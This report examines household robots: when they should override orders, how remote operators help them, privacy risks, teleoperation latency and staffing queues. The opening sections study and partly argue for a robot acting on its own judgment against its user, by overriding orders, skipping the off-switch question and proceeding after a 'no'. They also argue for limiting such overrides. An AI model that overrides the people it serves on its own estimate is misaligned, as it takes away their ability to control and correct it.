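*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extends the problem to a series of orders. Only the person knows her preferences, and her orders reflect them imperfectly. One robot follows each order exactly. Another estimates what she wants from all her orders so far and does whatever best fits that estimate, even if her latest order was for something else.

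Milli and colleagues show that if the person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers what the person wants from their past orders can always do at least as well as one that simply obeys the latest order, and usually does better. Suppose a resident has told the robot thirty times to keep bleach away from the wool rug, and one morning, half asleep, says yes to bleaching it. A robot that remembers the thirty orders has a good reason to check again.

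The advantage depends on the robot having a good model of what she cares about. If the model leaves out something important, the robot may override sensible orders whose purpose it doesn't recognize, and can do worse than one that simply obeys. Including things that turn out not to matter is a safer mistake, since it tends to make the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues also suggest checking for this problem by comparing the model with a person's early orders. A robot with a good model should agree with most of them, so if it disagrees with many of them from the start, it should suspect its model and keep obeying. They conclude that robots should sometimes depart from orders but should err on the side of obedience.

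Learning from a person's orders works when their mistakes are random, because those average out over many orders, but mistakes caused by ignorance recur. A resident who thinks vinegar and bleach are a good combination will keep approving it, and a robot that learns from her orders will only become more confident that she wants it. The robot would be right about what she wants, but she wants it because she has a false belief about what will happen. The robot needs a separate source of facts about chemicals, and it shouldn't revise those facts based on her orders.

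### When each of them knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The robot and the person still want the same thing, but each sees only part of the situation. The researchers look for the pair of strategies with the best average result.

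They found that even with a perfectly rational person, the best strategy for the robot is sometimes to act without giving her the chance to stop it. Suppose, in a version of the bottle example, that the robot has a sensor that can identify plain water with certainty, while the resident is at work and sees only a photo of a white bottle. She can only answer "yes" or "no", and the robot can't send her its reading. Knowing that one such bottle in twenty is dangerous, she will sensibly say no to all of them, so a robot that always waits for her approval never finishes a bathroom. If it instead sprays whenever its sensor shows water and otherwise puts the bottle down, it finishes most bathrooms without hurting anyone.

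If the resident knew everything the robot knew, this problem would disappear, because she could do at least as well as the robot. One remedy is for the robot to tell her what its sensor shows. Garber and colleagues confirm that more communication never makes the best achievable result worse. But limited communication can lead the robot to defer less often, because even a short message may allow a better joint plan in which the robot leaves fewer cases to the person. Adding a status message to the app therefore won't necessarily give the robot more reason to wait for permission.

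The best joint plan also requires each side to know the other's strategy. A resident would have to understand that the robot stays silent when its sensor has found water and asks when it has found something else. Few people will study their robot that closely. The plan also works only if the sensor is as reliable as the robot assumes. If the robot is as overconfident as one of the models that Pathak and Krishna tested, its belief that it knows better than the resident is a poor reason to skip the question.

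### After a "yes" and after a "no"

A robot that disagrees with an answer can refuse to go on after a "yes" or go on after a "no". Both are disobedient in a sense, but with the bottle they have very different consequences.

If the robot wrongly refuses after a "yes", the resident is left with an unfinished bathroom, a loss of 10. She also keeps all her authority, because she can pick up the bottle and spray it herself. Since that could be dangerous too, the robot should give its reason in a sentence, such as "If this is an acid, it will give off chlorine gas with the bleach," rather than refuse silently or just say that it can't do that. She then has the fact she was missing, and if she knows that the bottle holds water, she can say so and explain how she knows.

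Going ahead after a "no" is much harder to justify. The formula doesn't call for it in the standard example, because the robot already had reason not to spray, and a "no" adds to that reason unless the person is wrong more often than chance. The formula could favor spraying only if the robot was nearly sure beforehand that the bottle was harmless. Suppose the robot puts the probability of danger at one in a thousand, and a resident who is right 80% of the time says no. The probability rises to about 0.4%, which is still below the 1% limit, so under the formula the robot would spray anyway.

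The robot would gain little by overriding her. Spraying has an expected loss of about 4, compared with 10 for stopping, so it would save 6. But if the robot has misjudged the bottle and the true figure was 5% before she answered, her "no" raises it to about 17%, and spraying has an expected loss of 174. The robot would have to be more than 96% sure of its own estimate for spraying to be the better choice. She may also have meant something that the formula leaves out and that she can be right about without knowing any chemistry, for example that the baby is asleep next door or that she simply doesn't want her bathroom sprayed.

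The simplest rule for the bottle is that a "no" always stops the robot, and a "yes" allows it to continue but doesn't require it to. The smoking towel shows that the rule can't depend on the words "yes" and "no", because the dangerous answer changes with the phrasing of the question. Answering "no" to "Shall I turn off the hob?" leaves the ring on, and so does answering "yes" to "Shall I leave the hob on?" As with a child's answer, the rule should depend on whether the action makes the kitchen safer or more dangerous.

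Turning off a stove ring under a smoking towel is one of the few things a robot might reasonably do against an adult's stated wish. If she calls from the next room, "No, leave it, I'm cooking", she probably hasn't seen the towel. The robot should turn the ring off, tell her that a towel on it is smoking, and leave the ring on if she comes in and turns it back on. At worst, this delays dinner by a minute. The designer should keep the list of such exceptions short and show it to the household beforehand, because a robot that can overrule people whenever it believes there is danger will also overrule them when it is mistaken.

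## How does remote human help in home robots work, and what can the operator see?

When nobody at home can answer a help request, or they can only guess, the robot could ask its maker. A remote operator at the company can look at the smoking towel through the robot's cameras and move its arms. Several companies now sell household robots, or cleaning visits by them, with this kind of help. The companies provide it mainly for chores the robot hasn't learned yet, which affects when an operator can connect and what they can see.

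### A session in Expert Mode

1X's robot NEO works alone by default, according to its product page. The owner schedules chores in an app, and an AI model called Redwood directs them. For a chore NEO hasn't learned, the owner can book an Expert Mode session, in which a 1X staff member guides the robot remotely.

SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article about NEO, describes how an expert helps the robot remotely. The experts are 1X employees who work in the United States. They can connect only at an agreed time, after the owner lets them in with a spoken command or on a phone. The rings of light where NEO's ears would be glow in a different colour while the expert is connected. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about an adult's eye height, and steers the robot's movements. 1X also uses the session to train its AI, so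 NEO should need less help next time.

The Jerusalem Post reports that owners use the app to decide beforehand when an operator may take control and which tasks the robot will do. Owners can also mark rooms that the robot must not enter, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture.

Owners can also drive NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, using the app and a headset. An owner who is out could use the robot's hands to turn off the hob, which she can't do with a phone alone. But she would need the headset with her, and few people take one to work.

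### From the first test to late 2026

When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in 2025, a person wearing a headset controlled the robot for every task. According to SMARTmania, the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. 1X was open about the remote control, since it sells the remote helper as part of the product.

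Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, acknowledged that human operators would do most of the work at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the company regards teleoperation as a short-term step toward full autonomy. Børnich's statement is consistent with the product page, because a robot that can do only a few chores on its own will still need an expert for most of what a household wants done.

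It is hard to tell how much this has changed. In October 2026, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still described 1X's deliveries as plans rather than evidence of widespread use. By November, 1X's factory in California was building robots, and customers outside the United States could expect theirs in 2027 at the earliest. 1X's *NEO* order page promised "basic autonomy" and scheduled help with complex tasks on launch day in October 2025, and the product page used the same words a year later. Companies don't always update their web pages, so the repeated wording is only weak evidence that NEO still depends on experts as much as before.

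1X has also blocked cooking entirely for the first owners. This keeps NEO from starting fires, but residents will still cook, and a tea towel can end up against a hot ring. If the block covers every control on the cooker, NEO can't turn the hob off either. 1X could easily avoid this by letting NEO turn heat down but not up.

### Help by appointment

A booked session suits a problem that can wait. If NEO finds the unlabelled bottle in the morning, it can put the bottle down, and the owner can book an expert to help finish the bathroom that evening. The expert may not be able to identify the bottle either.

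The problem with the towel is too urgent to wait for an appointment. Even if an expert were free, the owner would have to give them access, and the robot is asking for outside help partly because the owner hasn't answered. Neither 1X's product page nor Jang and colleagues' launch announcement advertises an unscheduled or emergency connection. The company may have other ways to reach a robot in trouble, but a household shouldn't count on a service it hasn't been offered.

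The approval step limits how often help is available. The made-up figures below assume that the company offers emergency help, that the owner responds in time in 60% of emergencies, and that an operator is free in time in 90%, whether or not the owner does.

| Who can respond | Chance of a response in time |
|---|---|
| Owner alone | 60% |
| Operator, but only after the owner approves | 54% |
| Owner or operator, with emergency access agreed beforehand | 96% |

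An operator who needs the owner's approval can help only when the owner is available. They may still be worth calling, because they can steer the robot through something it can't do alone, such as gripping a towel. But they can't help in the 40% of emergencies when the owner's phone is in a coat pocket.

A company could fix this by asking owners, during setup, to let an operator connect without further approval if the robot detects smoke, a person on the floor or one of a few other listed dangers. Tesla's driverless taxis already have an exception like this. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the camera inside the car stays off during a ride unless the rider asks for support, the car needs to check who is in it, or an operator has to help in an emergency. A green indicator on the rear screen shows when the camera is on. People do far more private things at home than in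 a taxi, so a household would want a shorter list of exceptions and a clearer signal.

Emergency access also reduces privacy, mostly through false alarms. If a robot wrongly reports an emergency once a month and the home has a real one every ten years, an operator would connect for 120 false alarms for every real emergency. If each of those connections lasts two minutes, a stranger sees the home for four hours in ten years. Many people, though not all, would accept that in exchange for help with a fire. The company could reduce the intrusion by showing the operator a single picture first, letting an owner who sees the alert cancel the connection, and sending the owner a record of what the operator saw.

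The household also has to decide who else may give an operator access. If only the owner can, a babysitter who finds the towel can't get help from the company. But if anyone can do so by voice at any time, a seven-year-old could let a stranger look around the house. The rule for children's answers also applies here. A child may call for emergency help, because that makes the home safer, but may not start an ordinary session.

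### Services that keep an operator connected

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, avoids the approval problem by having an operator connected and watching for the whole visit. Its staff bring a humanoid robot to the customer's home, where it cleans for an hour. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says a human operator and AI jointly control each robot. The robot's basic jobs include wiping surfaces, vacuuming and mopping. It needs the operator's help to load a dishwasher, make a bed, clean a toilet or scrub a bath, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek article based on Reuters reporting.

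Tau also requires an adult to stay home. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that customers can't hand over a key or door code and go out, and that anyone present can stop the visit. The robot could therefore get help from either the adult, who knows the household, or the remote operator, who can move its arms.

Tau has switched off the robot's microphones to protect privacy, so the operator can speak to the resident but can't hear her. If the operator picks up the white bottle and she shouts from the hall that it's limescale remover, the operator won't hear the warning. She has to walk into view and wave, or stop the visit and lose the fee unless Tau chooses to refund it. A button that switched the microphones on for 30 seconds would protect her privacy nearly as well and let her tell the operator what she knows.

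A robot that relies on a constantly connected operator can still lose that connection. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) describes a cleaning that a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked without at first identifying herself as a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Cornelia Weinzierl, one of Tau's founders, said that heat had shut down the operator's equipment. Tau waived the charge and offered another visit, which went better, although the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping. The summary doesn't explain the taps, but an operator who can't hear a drip has one less way of noticing it. Weinzierl said that Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, so these may be early faults. Even so, a robot needs a safe default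 action in case its operator disconnects while it is on the stairs, just as it needs one in case a resident doesn't reply.

Other companies bring people in only when the robot struggles. Weave Robotics says its laundry-folding robot, Isaac, works on its own, and a staff member corrects it remotely for a few seconds when a fold goes wrong. Nobody has to book these corrections, so they are closer than Expert Mode to the help needed in an emergency, though a robot that only folds laundry will encounter few emergencies. Gatsby, another San Francisco cleaning service, leaves routine work to the robot and can pass harder tasks to a remote operator, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment*. It advertises that no human cleaner is in the home. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* notes that Gatsby hasn't fully explained what the operator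 can see or whether it stores any video.

One service in China sends an engineer to the home with the robot. In The Straits Times' *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, a reporter in Shenzhen describes a visit from a wheeled robot, a housekeeper and an engineer. The engineer got the robot over the flat's raised threshold, twice reattached a loose wire, took out a rubbish bag that the robot couldn't pull free, and adjusted the robot's unreliable internet connection. A remote operator could have done little about the wire or the threshold, and might have lost the picture when the connection failed. The engineer could also have smelled a gas such as chlorine. The hardware 1X lists for NEO includes cameras and microphones but no gas or smoke detector, so neither the robot nor its remote operator could detect a gas that isn't visible.

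Figure, a Californian company, emphasises how much its robot can do without people. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports Figure's claim that the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes without direct human intervention. By Figure's own count, which nobody has independently reviewed, the robot completed the whole task in only 56% of trials. A robot without remote operators offers more privacy, since no stranger watches the home live, but it has no operator to ask for help if it fails when nobody is home.

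### What blurring hides

1X has promised to blur people so that an expert can work in a home without watching the family. Software of this kind detects people in each frame and obscures them before the operator sees the video. It may miss someone half hidden behind a sofa or reflected in a mirror, and it may mistake a coat on a hook for a person and blur it.

Even when the software works perfectly, it can hide details that matter for safety. A blurred shape still shows the expert roughly where somebody is, but it may not show that the person is three years old, is crying, or has the white bottle in her hand. If the software removed people from the picture, the expert might not know a child was there and could swing the robot's arm into her.

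Blurring can also hinder a resident who wants to help. If she holds the bottle up to the camera to show the expert, software that blurs a wide margin around her may blur the bottle too. She should put it on the counter and step back, but she will only think of that if somebody tells her what the expert can see.

Blurring people leaves much of a family's private life visible. SMARTmania points out that the operator can still see the dishes in the sink and the letters on the table. Filtering the whole picture would hide more of this, but would also give the operator less visual information.

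Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*. In two surveys, people said they wanted protection from remote operators and preferred some visual filters to others. In an experiment, operators controlled a robot through different filters, and the researchers found one that balanced privacy well with the operator's ability to do the task.

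That result is encouraging for chores, but it doesn't show that operators would notice dangers. An operator can pick up a bottle by seeing its outline and position, but judging whether it is dangerous requires reading small print or noticing the colour of a liquid. Thin smoke has hardly any outline, so a filter that keeps edges and smooths out everything else could remove it from the picture while leaving the towel and the hob clear. The operator could then steer the robot past the fire without noticing it.

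A company could cheaply test whether the filter makes operators miss hazards. It could show them videos of ordinary kitchens, some with a smoking towel or a toddler holding a bottle, and compare their miss rates with and without the filter. A household would learn much more about safety from the results than from the share of chores the operators complete.

The robot's software has the unblurred picture, so it could also label what the blur hides, for example "small child, one metre from the hob, holding something". The expert would then learn what they need without seeing the child's face. These labels will sometimes be wrong, so the expert also needs a way to lift the blur briefly in an emergency, and the owner should get a message whenever that happens.

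### Rooms the robot may not enter

No-go zones are simpler than blurring, and they protect a room more completely as long as its door is shut, because the robot can't send anyone pictures of the inside. But NEO stays out of a forbidden room even when it is working alone, so it can't clean a bathroom that has been made a no-go zone.

NEO also can't check for problems in rooms the owner has closed off. Suppose water is running out from under the closed-off bathroom's door while she is at work. NEO can see the puddle in the hall and message her, but neither the robot nor an expert can go in to turn off the tap. If she has closed off the bedroom as well, the robot can't check whether a child who has stopped answering is in there.

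Most people who close a room to a home robot probably mean to keep out strangers rather than the robot. A company could offer three settings: open, open to the robot but not to an operator, and closed. With the second setting, the robot could go in by itself and turn off a running tap without sending pictures to anyone. It would still have to knock first, and many people would want it to delete its recordings of the room. A fourth setting could keep the room closed except in emergencies the owner has listed.

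Tau relies more on its operators. Its robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer chooses otherwise when booking, and customers can mark other rooms or objects as off-limits. Tau promises on its website, as quoted by KTVU, that the operator gets these instructions before the visit and doesn't take the robot into those areas. An operator can make a sensible exception if water is coming under a door, but can also make a mistake or ignore the instructions. If the robot's microphones were on, the resident could ask the operator to go in.

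### People who watch and people who store

An operator needs to see the home during the job. Most of the worst privacy failures so far have come from access beyond that.

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting every employee and contractor view customers' private videos. According to the FTC, one employee spent months watching thousands of recordings from female customers' cameras, including some in bedrooms and bathrooms, before a colleague noticed. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. It denied breaking the law and said it had dealt with the problems years earlier, before the FTC began its inquiry.

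The year before, MIT Technology Review had reported on leaked images from test versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum made by iRobot. One showed a woman on a toilet, and another showed a child lying on a hallway floor. iRobot had sent the images to another company for labelling, in which workers mark what each picture contains so that an AI model can learn from it. Some of these workers had posted the images in private social media groups. iRobot replied that the images came from development robots that it didn't sell, and that the people testing them had agreed in writing to the recording.

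Both cases involved stored images rather than a live operator. Ring's staff looked through recordings, and the Roomba images leaked from a supplier that most of the people in them had probably never heard of. A company that offered emergency help would avoid much of this risk if it stored no video or deleted it after a few days, and it could still help with the towel.

But robot makers have a strong reason to keep the video, because they train their AI on it. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that robotics companies now spend more than 100 million dollars a year buying real-world training data from specialised firms. Tau gets such data from its own visits and won't clean a home without recording. It keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it, and doesn't blur faces. Tau tells customers that the recording is why the service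 is so cheap, and that it can't remove a visit from a model it has already trained.

Tau sends live video only to an operator's station inside its own building, and the company that labels its footage can view recordings but not download them. Blocking downloads makes a leak like iRobot's less likely, though someone could still photograph a screen. Supervisors, support staff and engineers can also get access, and The Gadgeteer notes that staff can open stored video from outside the building.

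1X gives owners more choice. SMARTmania reports that the company promises NEO will work even if the owner doesn't share data. But Børnich has said that 1X can't improve the robot without data from customers' homes. An owner who refuses to share keeps more privacy but relies on other households for the training that makes the robot safer.

Some recordings help with safety. Tau keeps a record of each visit for seven years, including anything that went wrong. If a robot sprays the wrong bottle and injures a resident, the company needs to know what the operator saw and did, and the resident may need to know too. A few minutes of video around the accident could show this, and the company could delete the rest of the hour's video.

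Someone outside the company may also gain access to a robot. Fortune (2025) cites a story about a man who accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. If this can happen by accident, a deliberate attack is probably easier than owners imagine. An intruder controlling a humanoid robot could see through its cameras and use its hands to unlock a front door or turn on a hob. Børnich acknowledged that there is always some risk of a breach, but said 1X has several layers of protection. An emergency connection adds to this risk because it is designed to work without the owner. The company could reduce the danger by having the robot open the connection from inside the home, so that nobody outside can start one.

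TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* describes a poll that asked the outlet's WhatsApp followers how they felt about NEO learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 people who answered, 340 chose "Sounds awful and a total breach of privacy". Another 409 were unsure about the data but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome. The respondents were followers who chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The question was also about training an AI model, not about remote help. Some of the 340 might still accept a stranger's help with a kitchen fire if the company deleted the video afterwards, and a company that asks for permission for remote help and training together will lose those customers.

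### Guests and children

The owner who books a session can agree to it for herself and her own children, but other people in the home may never have had a choice. A dinner guest hasn't read 1X's terms, and a parent can't agree on behalf of a child's visiting friend.

Tau's cameras record guests with their faces unblurred. The company promises never to run the footage through facial recognition or match faces across visits. This protects guests from one kind of misuse, but it also means the robot can't tell a guest from a customer and treat the guest more carefully. Blurring everybody by default doesn't require recognising anyone, and is probably the better choice for ordinary chores.

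Guests can object only if they know somebody is watching. NEO's coloured rings are a good idea, but they also show other things, such as battery level, and a first-time visitor won't know what each colour means. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends clear notices at the entrances to places where robots work and clear indicators that a robot is present. Few people will put a sign on their front door. The robot could instead say aloud, "Someone from 1X can now see this room", when an expert connects and again when somebody new walks in. A guest who hears this can leave the room or ask the owner to end the session.

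Tau lets anyone present stop the visit, including guests and, as the rule is written, children. This protects people who never agreed to be recorded. Stopping an ordinary session usually leaves, at worst, an unfinished chore. In an emergency, however, a guest who doesn't want to be on camera could cut off the operator trying to move the burning towel. The robot should then offer to blur her rather than end the connection, and tell her to leave the kitchen, which also takes her off camera.

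## Can a remote operator answer in time?

Even if a household has agreed beforehand that an operator may connect when the robot detects smoke, help can come late. The robot may have to wait until an operator is free and has understood the scene. After that, every movement is subject to latency, usually a fraction of a second, because the operator's command takes time to reach the robot and the picture of the result takes time to come back.

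### Why delay makes people move and wait

A resident who reaches for the hob watches her hand and corrects its path as she goes. An operator with a delayed picture can't do this smoothly. If she sees the gripper to the left of the knob, she moves it right, sees no change yet, moves it further, and overshoots. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes operators overshooting in this way, waiting for the picture and then correcting in the opposite direction. It divides the delay into four parts:

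latency = sending the command + processing it + moving the body + returning the video

The robot's body parts move at the same time, so the slowest one the task needs determines how long the third part takes. A faster arm helps little if the robot also has to turn a slow torso.

Engineers first studied the problem for work in space and other places that people couldn't safely reach. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long people took over a simple handling task when the signal was late. They found that they could sometimes predict this time from measurements made without any delay. The prediction works because of a habit that Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, observed in most of his operators. Without being told to, they made a movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the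 next one. Roughly, then:

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × delay

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, checked this with a more capable arm. He used two videotape recorders to delay the picture by 3.5 seconds. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. They completed all three tasks by alternately moving and waiting, and the time they took rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay mattered most in the final positioning, which needed the most precision.

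Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to turn off a hob when there is no latency, and stops eight times along the way to wait out any delay. A latency of a quarter of a second adds two seconds in total, while Black's 3.5 seconds would add 28. Moving and waiting is also safest when nothing else in the room moves, because a toddler can walk up to the hob during a 3.5-second wait.

### How much delay people can cope with

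Some surgeons operate through robots from another room or another city, so they have good reason to measure small delays. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) tested 34 people, from medical students to experienced robotic surgeons, using a platform that swayed by a centimetre to imitate a patient's breathing and heartbeat. Two of the four tasks were moving sticks between holes with one hand and passing rings from one hand to the other.

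| Delay | Time to move the sticks | Time to move the rings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 s | 40.7 s |
| 70 ms | 32.1 s | 47.0 s |
| 100 ms | 34.1 s | 51.2 s |
| 150 ms | 42.3 s | 58.7 s |

A delay of 150 milliseconds made the ring task take 44% longer. Mistakes increased less than completion times, but rose steeply between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Nankaku and colleagues suggest 100 milliseconds as the limit for remote surgery. At that delay, the five experienced surgeons were about as fast as beginners with no delay. Every participant went through the delays from shortest to longest, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The delays were also constant, which is rare on real networks.

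Other experiments suggest looser limits. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), delay first made people significantly slower and less accurate at driving a mobile robot when it rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators steered a guidewire, the thin wire that doctors thread through blood vessels, over several real and simulated networks. In the worst condition, the delay was typically 392 milliseconds for commands and 523 for video, yet only one attempt failed, and the researchers attributed that to a fault in the robot.

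How much delay an operator can tolerate seems to depend on whether she can pause during the task. She can stop moving a guidewire or a cloth on a table whenever she likes, but a swaying target keeps moving while she waits for the image. With half a second of latency, she could probably still use a home robot to turn a knob, but she shouldn't use it to catch a falling pan.

### Latency in current humanoid robots

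The newest humanoid systems respond faster than that, at least in the laboratory. *HuMiT* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the robot begins a movement about 65 milliseconds after the operator does, and can catch a tossed ball. Cao and colleagues measured 245 milliseconds for another system, SONIC, which spends 200 of them collecting the next ten frames of the operator's movement before the robot acts on the first. The 65-millisecond figure comes from only 16 pairs of movements, but other groups report similar ones. *ExtremControl* (2026) gives 64 milliseconds with a virtual-reality headset, *Teleopit* (2026) gives 50 to 150, and *MIRROR* (2026), which tracks the operator with a camera, gives 170 to 250.

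None of these figures includes internet delay. Cao and colleagues sent their signals over local Wi-Fi, with the operator and the robot in view of the same camera. They also stopped timing when the robot moved, so a distant operator would have to wait longer for the video to arrive.

*Advice, not control* (2026), by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, reports that a signal between a car in its service and remote staff typically takes 150 milliseconds one way if the staff are in the United States and 250 if they are abroad. Adding a trip in each direction to Cao and colleagues' 65 milliseconds gives a total delay of 365 milliseconds for an operator in the United States and 565 for one abroad. The real remote connection in the guidewire experiment was much faster, at about 9 milliseconds for commands and 17 for video, which would give a total of about 90. These totals are rough, since a home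 uses neither Waymo's network nor the guidewire researchers'. But they suggest that the same robot could feel almost immediate over one connection and awkward over another. 1X's experts work in the United States, so distance will matter more once it ships NEO to other countries.

A company can make latency matter much less by letting the operator choose an action instead of steering the robot. The delay affects every correction she makes while steering the gripper to a stove knob, but it affects only one command if she selects "turn off the front left ring" and leaves the movement to the robot. This works only for movements the robot has learned, so she would still have to steer it through unfamiliar ones.

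### When the connection drops

A connection can also fail altogether. Headset control depends so heavily on the network that varying delays and lost data quickly disrupt it, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Network Latency Effect on Teleoperated-Robot with Extended Reality* (2025).

Self-driving vehicles normally stop somewhere safe when a remote operator doesn't answer in time. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway. Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over if they lose contact. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, but only from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles an hour, and the car checks the connection quality before accepting their commands. The Office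 of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven self-driving companies, objects that relying on a safe stop assumes a car can always reach a safe place without advice.

How a home robot can stop safely depends on what it is doing. If it loses contact with its operator while wiping a table, it can stand still. If it is carrying a pan of hot soup, it should put the pan down on the nearest clear surface rather than stand holding it until somebody comes home. A two-legged robot also has to keep its motors on to balance.

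Before each remote action, the robot should therefore check that it could end the action safely without the operator. An operator may then turn off the hob, because losing the connection partway would make things no worse. She should be much more reluctant to have the robot carry the smoking towel to the sink, because if the connection dropped on the way, the robot would be left holding a towel that might catch fire. In any case, she should turn off the hob first.

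The cause of some emergencies also cuts the robot's connection to the operator. A power cut turns off the Wi-Fi router, and an electrical fault that starts a fire may do the same. A mobile connection in the robot would help, as long as the local phone network still worked.

### Waiting for a free operator

A good connection adds only seconds to a job like turning off the hob, but waiting for a free operator can take minutes. Call centres have the same problem and often plan their staffing with a formula that the mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1917.

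Suppose a company has 1,000 robots in homes. Together they send 100 help requests an hour, and each request takes an operator six minutes. That is ten hours of work every hour, so on average ten operators are busy. If only ten were on duty, they could not reliably clear the backlog from a busy spell, so the company keeps 12 on duty.

Let a be the average number of busy operators (10), N the number on duty (12) and T the average time per request (six minutes). The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a robot has to wait:

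C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + X), where X = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a)

average wait = C × T/(N − a)

The terms before X in the denominator represent the cases in which 0 to N − 1 operators are busy, and X represents all the cases in which every operator is busy. With these numbers, C is about 0.45, and the average wait is about 80 seconds, including robots that get help at once. Robots that have to wait do so for three minutes on average.

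The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any operator can take any request, and that robots wait in line until an operator answers. It also assumes that handling times follow a particular distribution, with many short times and a few long ones.

In the earlier towel example, the fire starts after a minute. An operator needs 30 seconds to understand the picture, decide what to do and turn off the hob, which leaves 30 seconds for an operator to become free.

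| Operators on duty | Chance of having to wait | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45% | 81 s | 38% |
| 13 | 29% | 34 s | 22% |
| 14 | 17% | 16 s | 12% |
| 16 | 6% | 3 s | 3% |

With 12 operators, help comes too late in more than a third of such fires, even though each operator is idle for ten minutes of the hour. Four more operators nearly solve the problem, but each of the 16 is idle more than a third of the time, and a company that wants to save money will be tempted to employ fewer.

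The wait is also sensitive to small changes in demand. If the 1,000 robots send 110 requests an hour instead of 100, the average wait with 12 operators rises from 80 seconds to over four minutes. At 120 an hour, the operators have no spare time and the queue in the formula grows without limit, though in practice people would give up and close the app.

A larger company can keep a far smaller share of its robots waiting with the same ratio of staff to robots. With 10,000 robots, 1,000 requests an hour and 120 operators, only about 3% of robots have to wait, because quiet spells in some homes offset busy ones in others.

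### Letting the towel go first

The company doesn't have to answer requests in order. If the request about the smoking towel goes to the front of the queue, it waits only for the next operator to finish a job. With 12 operators, its average wait falls from 81 seconds to about 13, and the chance of waiting over 30 seconds falls from 38% to about 17%. The company can shorten the wait further by letting an emergency interrupt an operator who is helping to fold laundry. Folding can be paused, and the robot doing it needs to be able to stop safely anyway.

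The company could also keep one operator free for emergencies. If, as guessed earlier, each robot raises one false alarm a month and each alarm takes two minutes, 1,000 robots would produce a little over one false alarm an hour. The chance that the operator would be busy with one when a real fire started would be less than 5%. The company would need about five full-time staff to cover the post day and night. Their pay, shared among 1,000 households, would be a modest expense for a product that costs $20,000.

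For this to work, the robot has to recognise an emergency and mark its request as urgent. If it reports the towel as an ordinary request for help with tidying the kitchen, the request joins the ordinary queue. If robots mark too many trivial problems as urgent, real emergencies will soon have to wait for the emergency operator too.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's service offers the best-documented comparison. In February 2026, Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said the agents don't watch particular cars. When a car's software has low confidence about a situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of agents. An agent trained for that kind of request might check whether the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can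 reject the agent's advice.

Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car settles most of its questions itself before an agent replies. A home robot could copy this by asking early and continuing to work on the problem while it waits. Outsiders can't apply the Erlang formula to Waymo, though, because all seven companies the senator's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help.

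On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. A sudden spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in streets already jammed with traffic.

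Waymo's data, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, show 1,593 stoppages during San Francisco's December power outage. The count covers stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including one at a substation. The surge in stoppages also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. San Francisco complained to the state regulator about the long waits its 911 dispatchers had faced.

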